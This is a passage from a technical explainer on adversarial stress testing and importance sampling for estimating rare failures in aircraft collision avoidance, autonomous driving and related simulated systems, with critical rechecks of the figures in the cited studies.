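| Hold, hold, sharp | Failure | 0.0081 | −4.82 |

The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, and larger numbers have larger logarithms, so the failure with the highest sum is also the most likely one. Here, that is the single sharp turn. But the safe path has a higher sum than either failure. If the bonus for failing is zero, the penalty for miss distance must exceed 4.5, or the adversary will do best by letting the aircraft pass safely.

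### Searching for near mid-air collisions

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS. Both systems monitor nearby aircraft and give pilots instructions to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

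In the simulator, pilots manoeuvred at random according to a model learned from US radar data. When ACAS X issued an instruction, they obeyed it exactly after five seconds, or three for a follow-up. The sensors had no noise, so the adversary controlled only the pilots' own manoeuvres. The team drew starting positions that were likely to lead to a near-collision, and kept each one fixed throughout its search.

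ACAS X came as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the adversary could not observe the full situation. Instead of setting the manoeuvres directly, it chose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search can return to an earlier moment by replaying them. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of the seeds it has tried:

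1. At each recorded moment, add a new random seed if the search has tried fewer than 0.5·N^0.85 seeds there, where N is the number of visits to that moment.
2. Follow the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average total reward after choosing that seed, n is how often the search has chosen it, and c sets how strongly the search favours seldom-tried seeds.
3. On reaching an unrecorded moment, record it and finish the encounter with random seeds.
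4. Update the averages along the path, and save the path if its total reward is the highest so far.

After 1,000 visits to a moment, the first rule allows about 177 seeds, so the search mostly reuses seeds it has already tried. Each seed gives an ordinary draw from the pilot model, and the search finds rare encounters by combining these draws into unusual sequences.

With 2,000 simulations per starting position, the search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. With three aircraft and 1,000 simulations per starting position, it found them in 25 of 100. These counts do not give failure rates, because the team chose risky starting positions and the search then looked for the worst manoeuvres. Lee and colleagues cite separate simulations of about six million encounters, using a later version of ACAS X, that put the chance of a near-collision at roughly 1 in 5,700. When a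 search found no near-collision, the team could not tell whether none was possible from that starting position or the search had missed one.

The team also gave tree search and plain sampling equal computing time on a laptop. Tree search found more near-collisions as the time increased, while plain sampling found none, so the comparison can't show how much better tree search was. The 100 two-aircraft tree searches still used 200,000 simulated encounters, or about 11,000 for each near-collision reported.

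In several two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. An instruction to climb then sent the lower aircraft towards the higher one. Other cases required a pilot to fly against the instruction at first, or to accelerate suddenly towards an aircraft that was about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged such sudden manoeuvres even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the earlier alerts that warn pilots of nearby traffic. A failure may therefore be much less likely in flight than in the simulator.

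The three-aircraft tests exposed a design problem in ACAS X, which coordinates aircraft in pairs. In rare cases, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three then got identical instructions and converged without separating vertically. The developers already knew of this problem, which also affected TCAS, and were working on it.

Lee and colleagues report a likelihood for each near-collision, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one of the altitude crossings. Because the manoeuvres vary continuously, these likelihoods are probability densities, not the probabilities of the encounters. Switching from feet to metres rescales the density at every step, which can change which of two encounters of different lengths ranks as more likely.

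### Finding failures that another system avoids

A developer replacing one system with another may want to know where the new one is worse. Differential adaptive stress testing runs two copies of the simulator with the same seeds, one with the system under test and one with a baseline. The adversary gets the usual reward for the system under test. For the baseline, the signs of the failure bonus and miss distance are reversed, so the adversary loses reward if the baseline fails and gains more the further the baseline stays from failure. The total reward also includes the log-likelihoods of both paths.

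Lee and colleagues searched for encounters in which aircraft using ACAS X had a near-collision and aircraft using TCAS did not. They ran 3,000 pairs of simulations from each of 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each position. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained such a near-collision, and they came from 10 starting positions. When they searched instead for near-collisions that occurred with TCAS but not with ACAS X, they found 39 from 22 starting positions.

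The team notes that this agrees with plain-sampling studies, which also found ACAS X safer. The number of starting positions is better evidence than the number of paths, since several paths from the same start may be nearly identical. If the two systems were equally easy to defeat, a gap as large as 10 against 22 would arise by chance about one time in twenty. However, this count measures how often the search succeeds, which may differ from how often each system fails. Each search also took 8.1 million pairs of simulations, more than the six million encounters used to estimate the failure rate quoted above.

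The individual cases show trade-offs that a comparison of overall failure rates would not. ACAS X waits longer before alerting pilots, which reduces unnecessary alerts. In one encounter, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and ACAS X's late warning left too little time to respond. TCAS warned both pilots earlier and avoided the near-collision. In the opposite search, TCAS sometimes reversed its instructions just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, bringing them back together.

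### Guiding the adversary when failures are rare

An adversary that has never caused a failure has little to learn from. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that the log-likelihood term can even lead the adversary away from failures, because a mature system fails only after unlikely disturbances. In the three-step example, the term favours holding course, which is safe.

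Using miss distance in the reward helps by favoring near misses, provided that the tester can define such a distance. The timing of the reward also matters. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) adapts the tree search to software that predicts an aircraft's path, whose failures the tester can check for only at the end of a run.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the disturbances. They tested a simple driving model approaching a crosswalk. The network controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of them, and was penalized more the further a pedestrian was from the car at the end of a safe episode.

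| Pedestrians | Simulator steps, deep reinforcement learning | Simulator steps, tree search (reported) | Simulator steps, tree search (average single run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, starting 2 m from the lane's centre | 800,000 | 491 million | 4.9 million |
| One, starting 4 m away | 800,000 | 1.85 million | 18,500 |
| Two | 1 million | 1.6 billion | 16 million |

Koren and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search did. In the reported figures, this is true of the first and third cases, but the share in the second is 43%. For tree search, the team multiplied the average number of steps in a single search by 100 to reflect the runs needed for confidence in the result. The last column removes this factor. It shows that a single tree search took 6 and 16 times as many steps as deep reinforcement learning in the first and third cases,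 but about 1/43 as many in the second.

The crosswalk reward also departs from the original aim because it replaces the log-probability with −log(1+M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far a disturbance is from its average relative to its usual spread. For normally distributed disturbances, the log-probability is −M²/2 plus a constant. A path with three disturbances of M = 1 is therefore about 20 times as likely as a path with one disturbance of M = 3 and two of M = 0. But the crosswalk reward gives the more likely path −2.08 and the less likely path −1.39, so maximizing it can lead the adversary to the less likely failure.

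Some of the collisions were also of little use to a developer. In two of the three cases, the pedestrian was to blame for walking into the car's path. The third exposed a flaw in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which would require a formal definition of blame.

Where no miss distance is available, Koren and Kochenderfer use go-explore, an algorithm developed for video games with very rare rewards. It stores the moments it has reached, returns to a promising one by replaying the disturbances that led there, and explores at random from that point. The researchers compared it with tree search and deep reinforcement learning on three versions of the crosswalk task:

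- **With a distance reward:** all three methods found collisions, and deep reinforcement learning found the most likely ones.
- **Without it, over 50 steps:** deep reinforcement learning found none. Tree search found more likely collisions than go-explore.
- **Without it, over 100 shorter steps:** only go-explore found any.

The last two versions used the same physical situation and differed only in the length and number of steps. Go-explore's advantage therefore came from handling longer sequences, but the evidence comes from one simple scenario.

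### Carrying a failure into a costly simulator

The backward algorithm can follow go-explore and improve a known failure by training an adversary starting near the end of that failure. Once the adversary can cause a failure from there, training moves to earlier and earlier starting points until it reaches the beginning. The algorithm improved the collisions found by all three methods in the crosswalk comparison, although this extra training used batches ten times as large as those in the original searches.

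*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing and the Backward Algorithm* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) uses the same procedure to reduce the number of runs needed in a high-fidelity simulator. The method finds a failure in a low-fidelity simulator, then uses it as the starting example in the high-fidelity one. The short episodes that start near the end of the example quickly expose many failures that exist only because the low-fidelity simulator is inaccurate. If training moves the starting point back five times in a row without finding a failure, the method rejects the example.

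The table gives the results when the adversary's network started training from scratch in the slow simulator. The last column shows how many times as long a step in the slow simulator must take as a step in the fast one for the method to save computing time overall.

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Expensive steps, direct search | Expensive steps, backward algorithm | Cheap steps | Break-even cost ratio |
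|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 | 25,600 | 1.0 |
| Rounded positions and speeds | 46,800 | 13,320 | 57,200 | 1.7 |
| No filtering of sensor noise | 44,800 | 18,600 | 112,000 | 4.3 |
| Much simpler perception | 135,000 | 6,330 | 100,000 | 0.8 |

The method needed 4.7% to 44% as many steps in the slow simulator as a direct search did. In the noise-filtering case, it saves time only if a slow step takes at least 4.3 times as long as a fast one. Reusing the network trained in the fast simulator reduced the slow steps further, to as little as 6.1% in two cases. But in other trials, Koren and colleagues found that reusing the network failed where starting from scratch succeeded.

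They then tried DriveSim, NVIDIA's detailed driving simulator. After 265,450 steps in a faster simulator, the method found a collision in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took 10 hours. At that speed, a direct search of 45,000 steps would take more than four days, but they did not run one. The simple driving model still controlled the car.

### Harder systems and less likely failures

More recent tests show that an adversary can make a commercial system fail, but it may not find the most likely failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-driving truck's planning software as another vehicle cut in front of the truck. The adversary added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Plain sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 episodes over 26 hours. The adversary trained for 1,000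 episodes in nine hours, then caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 further episodes.

These collisions followed a similar pattern and had an average log-probability of −2,870. A diffusion model, which generates whole sequences of errors, caused collisions in only about 3% of its episodes, but those collisions had an average log-probability of −1,491. The adversary's failures were therefore far from the most likely ones. Warner and colleagues found that the adversary first added errors in an unhelpful direction, then switched to those that caused the collision.

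Other versions deliberately give up some likelihood. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained an adversary to steer two ships towards a third that was trying to avoid them. Their reward favours smooth courses but also guides the ships towards interception. Over five training runs, the adversary caused collisions in an average of 67 of 100 traffic situations. Each run took about five days on 64 processor cores. Giving the adversary a memory of earlier observations, to make up for hidden parts of the simulator, raised the average by less than two collisions.

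A tester may also have no probability model for the other road users. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) replaces the log-likelihood with a classifier trained on people's judgements of which moments are dangerous. In one highway scenario, the median share of moments in which the car responded improperly rose from 21% to 32%. Developers therefore have more improper responses to study, but the method doesn't estimate how likely those responses are.

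### How this differs from DeepMind's failure predictor

DeepMind's predictor learns from weaker versions of the agent, while the adversary in adaptive stress testing learns against the system under test. The adversary can therefore find failures that no weaker version had, and it needs no training logs. However, every search requires many runs of the tested system, although a trained adversary can sometimes be reused in similar situations.

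DeepMind's tester also chooses the initial condition of an episode, while the adversary chooses what happens after it. The adversary's choices require control of the simulator's randomness, and the reported likelihoods exclude the probability of the starting position. In one encounter where ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, the team was unsure whether aircraft could normally reach the starting position.

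Adaptive stress testing alone finds examples of failure but does not estimate the probability of failure. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, note that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failure. If the search has found the true optimum, this limit applies to each failing path separately, but not to their total probability. If the earlier example lasted 50 steps and any sharp turn caused a failure, the system would fail in about 40% of episodes, but the most likely failing path would have a probability of only about 0.00006.

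As with Indago, the share of tests that end in failure is not a failure rate, and tree search provides no practical formula for the weights that would correct it. Later methods can estimate failure probabilities with a trained adversary because the weights can be calculated when a neural network draws disturbances from a known distribution.

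## Turning learned disturbances into failure probabilities

A stress-testing adversary can serve as a proposal distribution over whole rollouts if it is a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over disturbances at every step, such as the mean and spread of a gust of wind, and the simulator samples from it. The tester can then calculate how much more likely each sequence of disturbances is under the adversary than in normal operation, and reweight the failures accordingly.

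### The weight of a whole rollout

Let P(xₜ | sₜ) be the natural probability of disturbance xₜ in state sₜ, and Q(xₜ | sₜ) its probability under the adversary. The probability of a complete rollout also depends on the starting state, the agent's choices and the simulator's response to them. Delecki and colleagues show that these parts cancel, because they are the same under both distributions. The importance weight is therefore a product over the steps:

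w = P(x₁ | s₁)/Q(x₁ | s₁) × P(x₂ | s₂)/Q(x₂ | s₂) × … × P(x_T | s_T)/Q(x_T | s_T)

The tester needs to control the disturbances and know their natural probabilities, but doesn't need a formula for the agent or the simulator. In the earlier aircraft example, the natural probabilities of holding course, turning gently and turning sharply were 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. Suppose an adversary changes these to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The path "hold, hold, sharp" then has a weight of (0.9/0.5) × (0.9/0.5) × (0.01/0.3), or 0.108. The adversary produces this path in 7.5% of rollouts, and multiplying that rate by the weight gives the path's natural probability of 0.81%.

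### How small mismatches multiply

The spread of the weights depends on their second moment, which is the average squared weight under the adversary. If the steps are independent, the second moment for the whole rollout is the product of the second moments for each step. Each factor is at least 1, and equals 1 only if the adversary leaves the natural distribution unchanged. For normally distributed disturbances, shifting the mean by 0.31 standard deviations gives a second moment of 1.1 per step. The table shows how the product grows with the number of steps.

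| Steps in a rollout | Second moment of the weight |
|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 45 |
| 100 | about 14,000 |
| 200 | about 190 million |

At 100 steps, 50,000 rollouts have an effective sample size of about four.

A large second moment isn't always harmful, because only the weights of failing rollouts enter the estimate. A shift that makes failures more common can give them small, nearly equal weights, which is what the tester wants. Shifts that don't affect the outcome are harmful because each one increases the variance without producing more failures. The truck adversary trained by Warner and colleagues made such shifts when it first added errors in an unhelpful direction.

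In principle, the product need not vary at all. Let v(s) be the chance of failure from state s, and suppose that disturbance x always leads from s to the same next state s′. The best proposal is then

Q(x | s) = P(x | s) · v(s′)/v(s)

Suppose a sharp turn has a natural probability of 1% and leads to a 10% chance of failure, while holding course leads to a 0.01% chance. This rule then chooses the sharp turn 91% of the time. The weight at each step is v(s)/v(s′). Along a failing rollout the intermediate terms cancel, leaving v(s₁), the chance of failure from the starting state, so every failing rollout from that state has the same weight. As with the perfect proposal for initial conditions, the tester would need to know the failure probability in advance, but a learned approximation of v can still help.

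The same product arises when researchers evaluate one policy using data collected under another. A common remedy is to weight each reward only by the steps that led up to it. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) found that this does not always reduce variance in finite-length rollouts. The paper also gives conditions under which the variance of ordinary weights grows exponentially with length, while that of the alternatives grows only polynomially.

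### Accelerated Policy Evaluation: one step at a time

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, avoid multiplying weights over a rollout. Their method, Accelerated Policy Evaluation (APE), learns v(s) by updating it after every step:

v(s) ← (1−α) · v(s) + α · P(x | s)/Q(x | s) · (r + v(s′))

Here r is 1 if the step ends in failure and 0 otherwise, and α is a learning rate that shrinks over time. As v improves, the method moves the adversary towards the best proposal above. A minimum value for Q limits the weight of any single step. The reported failure probability is the learned value of v at the starting state.

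Each update relies on the estimate v(s′), so an error about a later state spreads back to the estimate for the starting state. A weighted average over whole rollouts is unbiased for any proposal that meets the support condition, whereas APE's estimate can be biased until learning has converged. APE provably converges when the states and disturbances are few enough to list in a table.

In a small grid world where the agent failed about four times in 1,000, plain sampling needed 35 times as many episodes as APE (19,306 versus 552). But APE's episodes were longer, so plain sampling needed only about nine times as many simulator steps, which are a closer measure of the computation required.

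For larger problems, the team represents v with a Gaussian process and the adversary with a normalising flow, a network that can produce complicated distributions and calculate their probabilities. They tested this on a car turning left across the path of another car, with a crash rate of 1.7 in a million. The adversary would have seen almost no crashes in natural driving, so they started it from a more varied distribution skewed towards crashes. After training, it caused a crash in 75% of episodes.

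Over five repeats, APE's estimates averaged 2.8 in a million, with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million. Xu and colleagues compare APE's roughly 1,000 episodes with the 1.76 million that plain sampling needs for a 95% chance of seeing a crash. Plain sampling would match APE's standard deviation with about 200,000 episodes, so it is fairer to say that APE needs about 200 times fewer episodes.

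On this task, an estimator that always returned zero would have had a lower root mean squared error than APE (1.7 versus 3.1 per million). The cross-entropy baseline caused crashes even more often than APE, but its estimates were close to zero in every repeat. Xu and colleagues suspect that it had concentrated on a subset of the failures. Mean squared error is a poor way to compare methods here because it can favor estimates near zero, which are the most dangerous mistake.

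APE had no clear advantage when failures were more common. On a lunar lander that failed 1.3 times in 1,000, APE's standard deviation was about three times that of plain sampling. The team wrote in their discussion that APE had the lower variance on this task, but their table shows the opposite.

### Learning from complete failing rollouts

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) keeps the full product of weights and presents two ways to train the proposal. Both extend the cross-entropy method, so they need a score for each rollout and raise the failure threshold gradually.

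The policy-gradient method runs a batch of rollouts and makes the disturbances in rollouts above the current threshold more likely, counting each rollout in proportion to its weight. The value-based method learns the probability of failure after each disturbance and fits the proposal to the earlier rule for Q(x | s), which requires the disturbance to fully determine the next state.

The team tested both on a controller that balances an inverted pendulum against random torques for 20 steps. The pendulum falls about once in 51,000 rollouts, to the left or the right. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true rate, with the standard deviation over ten trials of 50,000 rollouts each.

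| Number of proposals | Cross-entropy method | Policy gradient | Value-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −52 ± 5 | −51 ± 2 | −56 ± 33 |
| 2 | −25 ± 21 | −4 ± 12 | −19 ± 31 |
| 4 | −5 ± 48 | +2 ± 27 | −20 ± 37 |

A single policy-gradient proposal tended to learn to push the pendulum in only one direction, and it missed half of the falls. Its estimates still varied by only two percentage points, so they match the confident underestimates described by the theorem of Arief and colleagues.

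Using two proposals nearly removed the error. After each batch, the method assigns every rollout to the proposal most likely to have produced it, then trains each proposal only on the rollouts assigned to it. One learns to push left and the other right. The importance weights use the average probability under both proposals, so a rollout that either one could have produced does not get an extreme weight. The value-based proposals did not specialise, which Corso and colleagues attribute to training both on a shared store of past steps.

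Adding natural rollouts, as in a defensive mixture, did not improve the estimates. The team suggests this is because the natural rollouts never failed and so contributed nothing. In early trials, neither method worked when each step had many disturbance variables.

### NASA's first method: shifting the natural disturbances

Two NASA researchers, Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, built a proposal from an ordinary stress-testing adversary in 2023. The adversary recommends a disturbance π(s) in each state. With probability ε, the method ignores the recommendation and draws a natural disturbance. Otherwise, it draws a natural disturbance and adds π(s) to it. If natural disturbances average zero, the proposal is

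Q(x | s) = ε · P(x) + (1−ε) · P(x − π(s))

This limits the weight of each step to 1/ε, but the weights multiply over a rollout. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 20 for one step and 20¹⁰, about ten trillion, for ten steps. A defensive mixture over whole rollouts would limit the total weight to 20, because the tester would choose between natural and shifted disturbances once, at the start, instead of at every step.

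The researchers tested the method on an aircraft drifting towards a runway for ten steps in gusty wind. The aircraft did not steer, so they could calculate the true probability of landing too far from the centre line, 4.02 × 10⁻¹³. After 25,000 training episodes, 10 million weighted rollouts gave an estimate of 3.25 × 10⁻¹³, 19% too low. The measured standard error was 1.38 × 10⁻¹³, or 42% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 14 trillion rollouts to reach that precision.

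The true error is probably much larger than the measured one, because the adversary controls only the wind. The method draws the aircraft's starting position from its natural distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around the centre line, and the aircraft fails if it lands more than 1 unit away. In about half of all natural failures, the aircraft starts at least 0.53 units off centre, which is more than five standard deviations. Only about one in 10 million natural starts is that extreme. The rarity of these starts alone makes the true standard error about 300% of the failure probability, however well the adversary chooses the wind. To reduce this error, the tester would also have to shift the starting positions.

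Lipkis and Agogino warn that estimates are consistently too low when the adversary has not finished learning, and that quality tends to suffer over long rollouts. Their slides describe a test on ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small uncrewed aircraft. The adversary caused a near-collision in 97% of rollouts, but the slides give no failure probability.

### NASA's replacement: Markov chains in place of weights

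Lipkis and Agogino abandoned importance weights in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025). They argue that the variance of the estimate can become very large, or even infinite, when the proposal differs from the ideal one, and that more disturbance variables and steps magnify the difference. An estimated probability can even exceed 1. They also object to measuring error on a linear scale when the probability is tiny. In the runway test, the interval of three standard errors on either side of the estimate ran from zero to 7.4 × 10⁻¹³, which gives no useful lower limit.

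Their replacement uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way of sampling by making repeated random changes:

1. Use adaptive stress testing to find a likely sequence of disturbances x that causes a failure.
2. Change the disturbances at random to get a new sequence x′, and run the system.
3. If the system still fails, accept x′ with probability P(x′)/P(x), or always if x′ is more likely than x. Otherwise keep x.
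4. Repeat from step 2.

In the long run, the chain visits failures in proportion to their natural probability. Starting it from a likely failure avoids a long initial search. But the sampled failures alone do not show how common failures are among all rollouts, so estimating the failure probability requires another stage.

That stage uses d(x), the closest the system comes to failing during the rollout, which is zero if it fails. The method multiplies the natural probability of each sequence by exp(−κβd(x)), where β sets the scale and κ is the strength of the penalty. With κ = 0, this is the natural distribution. As κ increases, safe rollouts become less and less likely, until only failures remain. The failure probability p follows from the average distance at each strength:

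ln p = −β ∫₀^∞ (average of d(x) at strength κ) dκ

The tester picks many values of κ at random, runs a chain for each, and combines the averages to estimate the logarithm of p. An error in this logarithm corresponds to a factor by which the estimate of p may be too high or too low.

The method has three requirements that plain sampling does not:

- a measure of distance to failure that can guide the search;
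- control over all randomness, so that the same disturbances always give the same outcome;
- a known failure from which to start.

DeepMind's tests did not meet the second requirement, because the tester controlled only the initial condition.

Lipkis and Agogino tried the method on a drone whose altitude changes at random over five steps, with a standard deviation of 1 metre per step. The drone fails if it drops 15 metres, and the probability of this is 9.85 × 10⁻¹². After 100,000 training episodes, 10 million trials gave an estimate 13% too low. The standard error was 0.575 on the logarithmic scale, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate.

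Importance sampling would have worked very well on this example. The most likely failure is a drop of 3 metres at every step. Shifting the mean of each disturbance to that value gives a relative variance of about 8 per rollout, so about 800 rollouts give an estimate with a 10% error. The test therefore shows that the new method works, but not that it is better than importance sampling with good weights.

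Over 1,000 repeats, the estimates were on average 0.7 standard errors too high. With a standard error of 0.575, a typical estimate is about 50% too high, though overestimating the failure probability is safer than underestimating it. Lipkis and Agogino observe that this bias shrinks with more samples but do not explain it. One likely cause is that every chain starts from a failure, so its first rollouts are closer to failing than they should be.

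In a second example, a programming mistake left diagonal corridors in which a drone did not correct its position. The method produced many of these failures, while plain sampling found none in the same number of trials. The researchers did not estimate the failure probability for this example, so the published evidence on accuracy comes from a single five-step problem with one failure mode. If a problem had several separate failure modes, a chain that makes small changes could stay in the mode where it started.

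### A proposal that responds to the state

Delecki and colleagues keep the importance weights but change how the proposal is trained. Their proposal is a normal distribution, and two small neural networks compute its mean and spread from the current state. The proposal starts close to the natural distribution, and training minimises the average of −ln Q over failing rollouts.

This objective is mass-covering, meaning it favours proposals that give every failure some probability. If the proposal makes half of the failures almost impossible, −ln Q becomes very large for them, and the average rises sharply. But the cross-entropy and policy-gradient methods have the same objective, and both missed half of the pendulum's falls. The penalty applies only to failures in the training sample, so the method also has to collect a sample that includes every kind of failure.

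It does this partly by smoothing the boundary between safe and failed rollouts. A rollout with score f and failure threshold γ counts as

1 / (1 + exp(−(f − γ)/β))

where β, unlike the β in NASA's method, sets the width of the boundary. With β = 0.01, the value used in the tests, a rollout that falls short of the threshold by 0.01 counts as 0.27 of a failure, and one that falls short by 0.05 counts as 0.007. Near misses can therefore guide the training before the system has failed. The final estimate uses the real threshold and counts only actual failures.

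The method also keeps a set of rollouts that it updates as a Markov chain. In each round, it draws new rollouts from the proposal and pairs each with one in the set. The new rollout replaces the old one with a probability equal to the ratio of their smoothed weights, capped at 1. The method then refits the proposal to the updated set. This prevents a single rollout with an extreme weight from dominating the refitting, as it can in the policy-gradient method. Every rollout, including those from early rounds, enters the final estimate with the weight it had when drawn.

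The team compared four methods on four simulated systems:

| System | Failure probability | Steps | Disturbance variables per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0.0000196 | 20 | 1 |
| Car approaching a pedestrian crossing | 0.0000590 | 100 | 5 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.0000223 | 40 | 1 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 0.0000659 | 200 | 6 |

Each method had ten trials of 50,000 rollouts. The true probabilities come from 10 million plain rollouts. The next table gives the average error as a percentage of the true probability, with the standard deviation over the trials. The figure in brackets is the average absolute error.

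| Method | Pendulum | Crossing | Aircraft | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | −39 ± 99 (81) | +15 ± 36 (28) | +30 ± 55 (54) | +39 ± 88 (74) |
| Cross-entropy | −54 ± 5 (53) | −22 ± 11 (22) | −18 ± 50 (26) | +63 ± 175 (113) |
| Policy gradient | −41 ± 28 (47) | −26 ± 55 (41) | −91 ± 10 (91) | −91 ± 45 (94) |
| State-dependent proposal | −4 ± 6 (6) | −2 ± 13 (9) | −5 ± 27 (18) | +6 ± 10 (9) |

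The new method's average error stayed within 6% on every system, which is about the smallest error the benchmark can measure. For the pendulum, 10 million plain rollouts contain only about 196 falls, so the reference value itself has a standard error of about 7%.

Plain sampling is unbiased, so its large average errors are due to chance. Each trial of 50,000 rollouts produces about one pendulum fall. To match the new method's standard deviations, plain sampling would need about 280 times as many rollouts on the pendulum, 30 times on the F-16, 20 times on the crossing and 12 times on the aircraft. These ratios are rough because each is based on ten trials, but they include the rollouts used for training.

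The cross-entropy method's estimate was 54% too low on the pendulum, with a spread of only 5 points. This version draws disturbances independently of the state, and it learned to push in only one direction, so it sampled one of the two failure modes. The new proposal pushes the pendulum whichever way it is already leaning, so a single normal distribution can produce falls on both sides. In the aircraft test, the cross-entropy method likewise sampled more intruders below the tested aircraft than above it, while the new method sampled both evenly.

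Responding to the state also helps with long rollouts, because the proposal can concentrate its changes on the steps where they matter most for causing a failure. The F-16 has to roll its wings level before it pulls up. The new method increases the error in the measured roll angle just before the pull-up, which delays the manoeuvre until it is too late. The cross-entropy method cannot time its changes by the aircraft's state. Its average disturbance was small, and Delecki and colleagues infer that it had to spread its draws widely to cause any crashes. A wide spread at all 200 steps makes the weights very uneven, which is consistent with the method's standard deviation of 175%.

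The policy-gradient method underestimated the failure probability by 91% on both aircraft systems. Its result on the pendulum is close to what Corso and colleagues got with one proposal, but much worse than the 4% average error they got with two. The benchmark may therefore understate how accurate the method can be.

### Larger disturbance spaces and a commercial planner

A proposal can also cover the whole sequence of disturbances if it has few enough parameters to learn. An F-16 rollout contains 1,200 disturbance values, and a normal distribution over all of them has about 720,000 separate variances and covariances. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) uses a mixture of normal distributions, each of which describes the main variation along a few learned directions. With ten directions, each distribution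 would need only about 12,000 values. The paper tests the method on an aircraft ground collision avoidance system.

Outside such benchmarks, Warner and colleagues tested a commercial truck planner with an adversary and a diffusion model. The adversary's collisions were far less likely than those the diffusion model found. The paper reports no failure probability, but a proposal centred on the adversary's collisions would almost never draw the likelier ones, so its estimate would probably be far too low.

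Warner and colleagues assumed the largest sensor errors that a safety specification might allow, rather than measuring the truck's actual errors. The assumed errors had a standard deviation along the road of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the other vehicle. Even a correct estimate of the failure probability would therefore apply to a truck whose sensors only just meet such a specification, and the real sensors may be more accurate.

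## Road tests of automated vehicles built from stand-in driving models

Most disturbances to a car on a motorway are other drivers' manoeuvres. In simulated traffic, the vehicles around a tested car make more than 350 manoeuvres per mile, and an adversary that altered them all would have to multiply hundreds of importance weights. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) alter fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres and leave the rest as human drivers would make them. They choose which to alter by predicting crashes with a surrogate, a standard driving model that stands in for the tested car. The tester therefore doesn't need the car's software or training logs.

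### Altering one manoeuvre at a time

The team first built natural traffic from recordings of drivers in Michigan. Every second, each simulated driver picks one of 33 manoeuvres: 31 levels of acceleration or braking, or a lane change to either side. The probabilities match how often real drivers made each choice in a similar situation. The test traffic follows the same model except at critical moments, which the method handles as follows:

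1. For each nearby vehicle and each manoeuvre u it could make in situation s, multiply the natural probability P(u | s) by the predicted chance that the manoeuvre leads to a crash with the tested car. Call the product V(u | s).
2. Add up V over all the manoeuvres of each vehicle to get its total, C(s).
3. Pick the vehicle with the highest total. If that total is above a threshold, such as zero, draw the vehicle's manoeuvre from Q(u | s) = ε · P(u | s) + (1−ε) · V(u | s)/C(s).
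4. Draw all other manoeuvres from their natural distributions.

This is a defensive mixture for a single decision, where ε is the share given to the natural distribution. For example, suppose a vehicle is slightly ahead of the tested car in the next lane, ε is 0.5, and the total C is 0.0001.

| Neighbour's manoeuvre | Natural probability | Predicted crash chance | Product, V | Probability in the test | Importance weight |
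|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.979 | 0 | 0 | 0.4895 | 2 |
| Brake | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Cut in | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.00008 | 0.4005 | 0.0025 |

The neighbour cuts in about 400 times as often as in natural traffic, so a crash after this cut-in has a weight of 0.0025. If a test includes several critical moments, the tester multiplies their weights. In the experiments, critical moments occurred about 5 to 7 times per mile, or fewer than twice in a typical 400-metre test, so there were few weights to multiply.

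Feng and colleagues prove that the variance has two parts. One depends on how well the proposal suits the altered manoeuvres and doesn't grow with the amount of ordinary traffic. The other comes from everything left unaltered and is small only if the altered manoeuvres largely determine whether the car crashes. The proof assumes that the altered manoeuvres are independent of the rest, which is only roughly true because drivers react to each other.

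The crash probabilities are predicted using a stand-in driving model that combines two standard models, one for following the car ahead and one for changing lanes. Reinforcement learning estimates how likely the stand-in is to crash when following another vehicle. This computation took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. For other situations, the method predicts the stand-in's next move and averages the car-following crash estimates over the possible outcomes.

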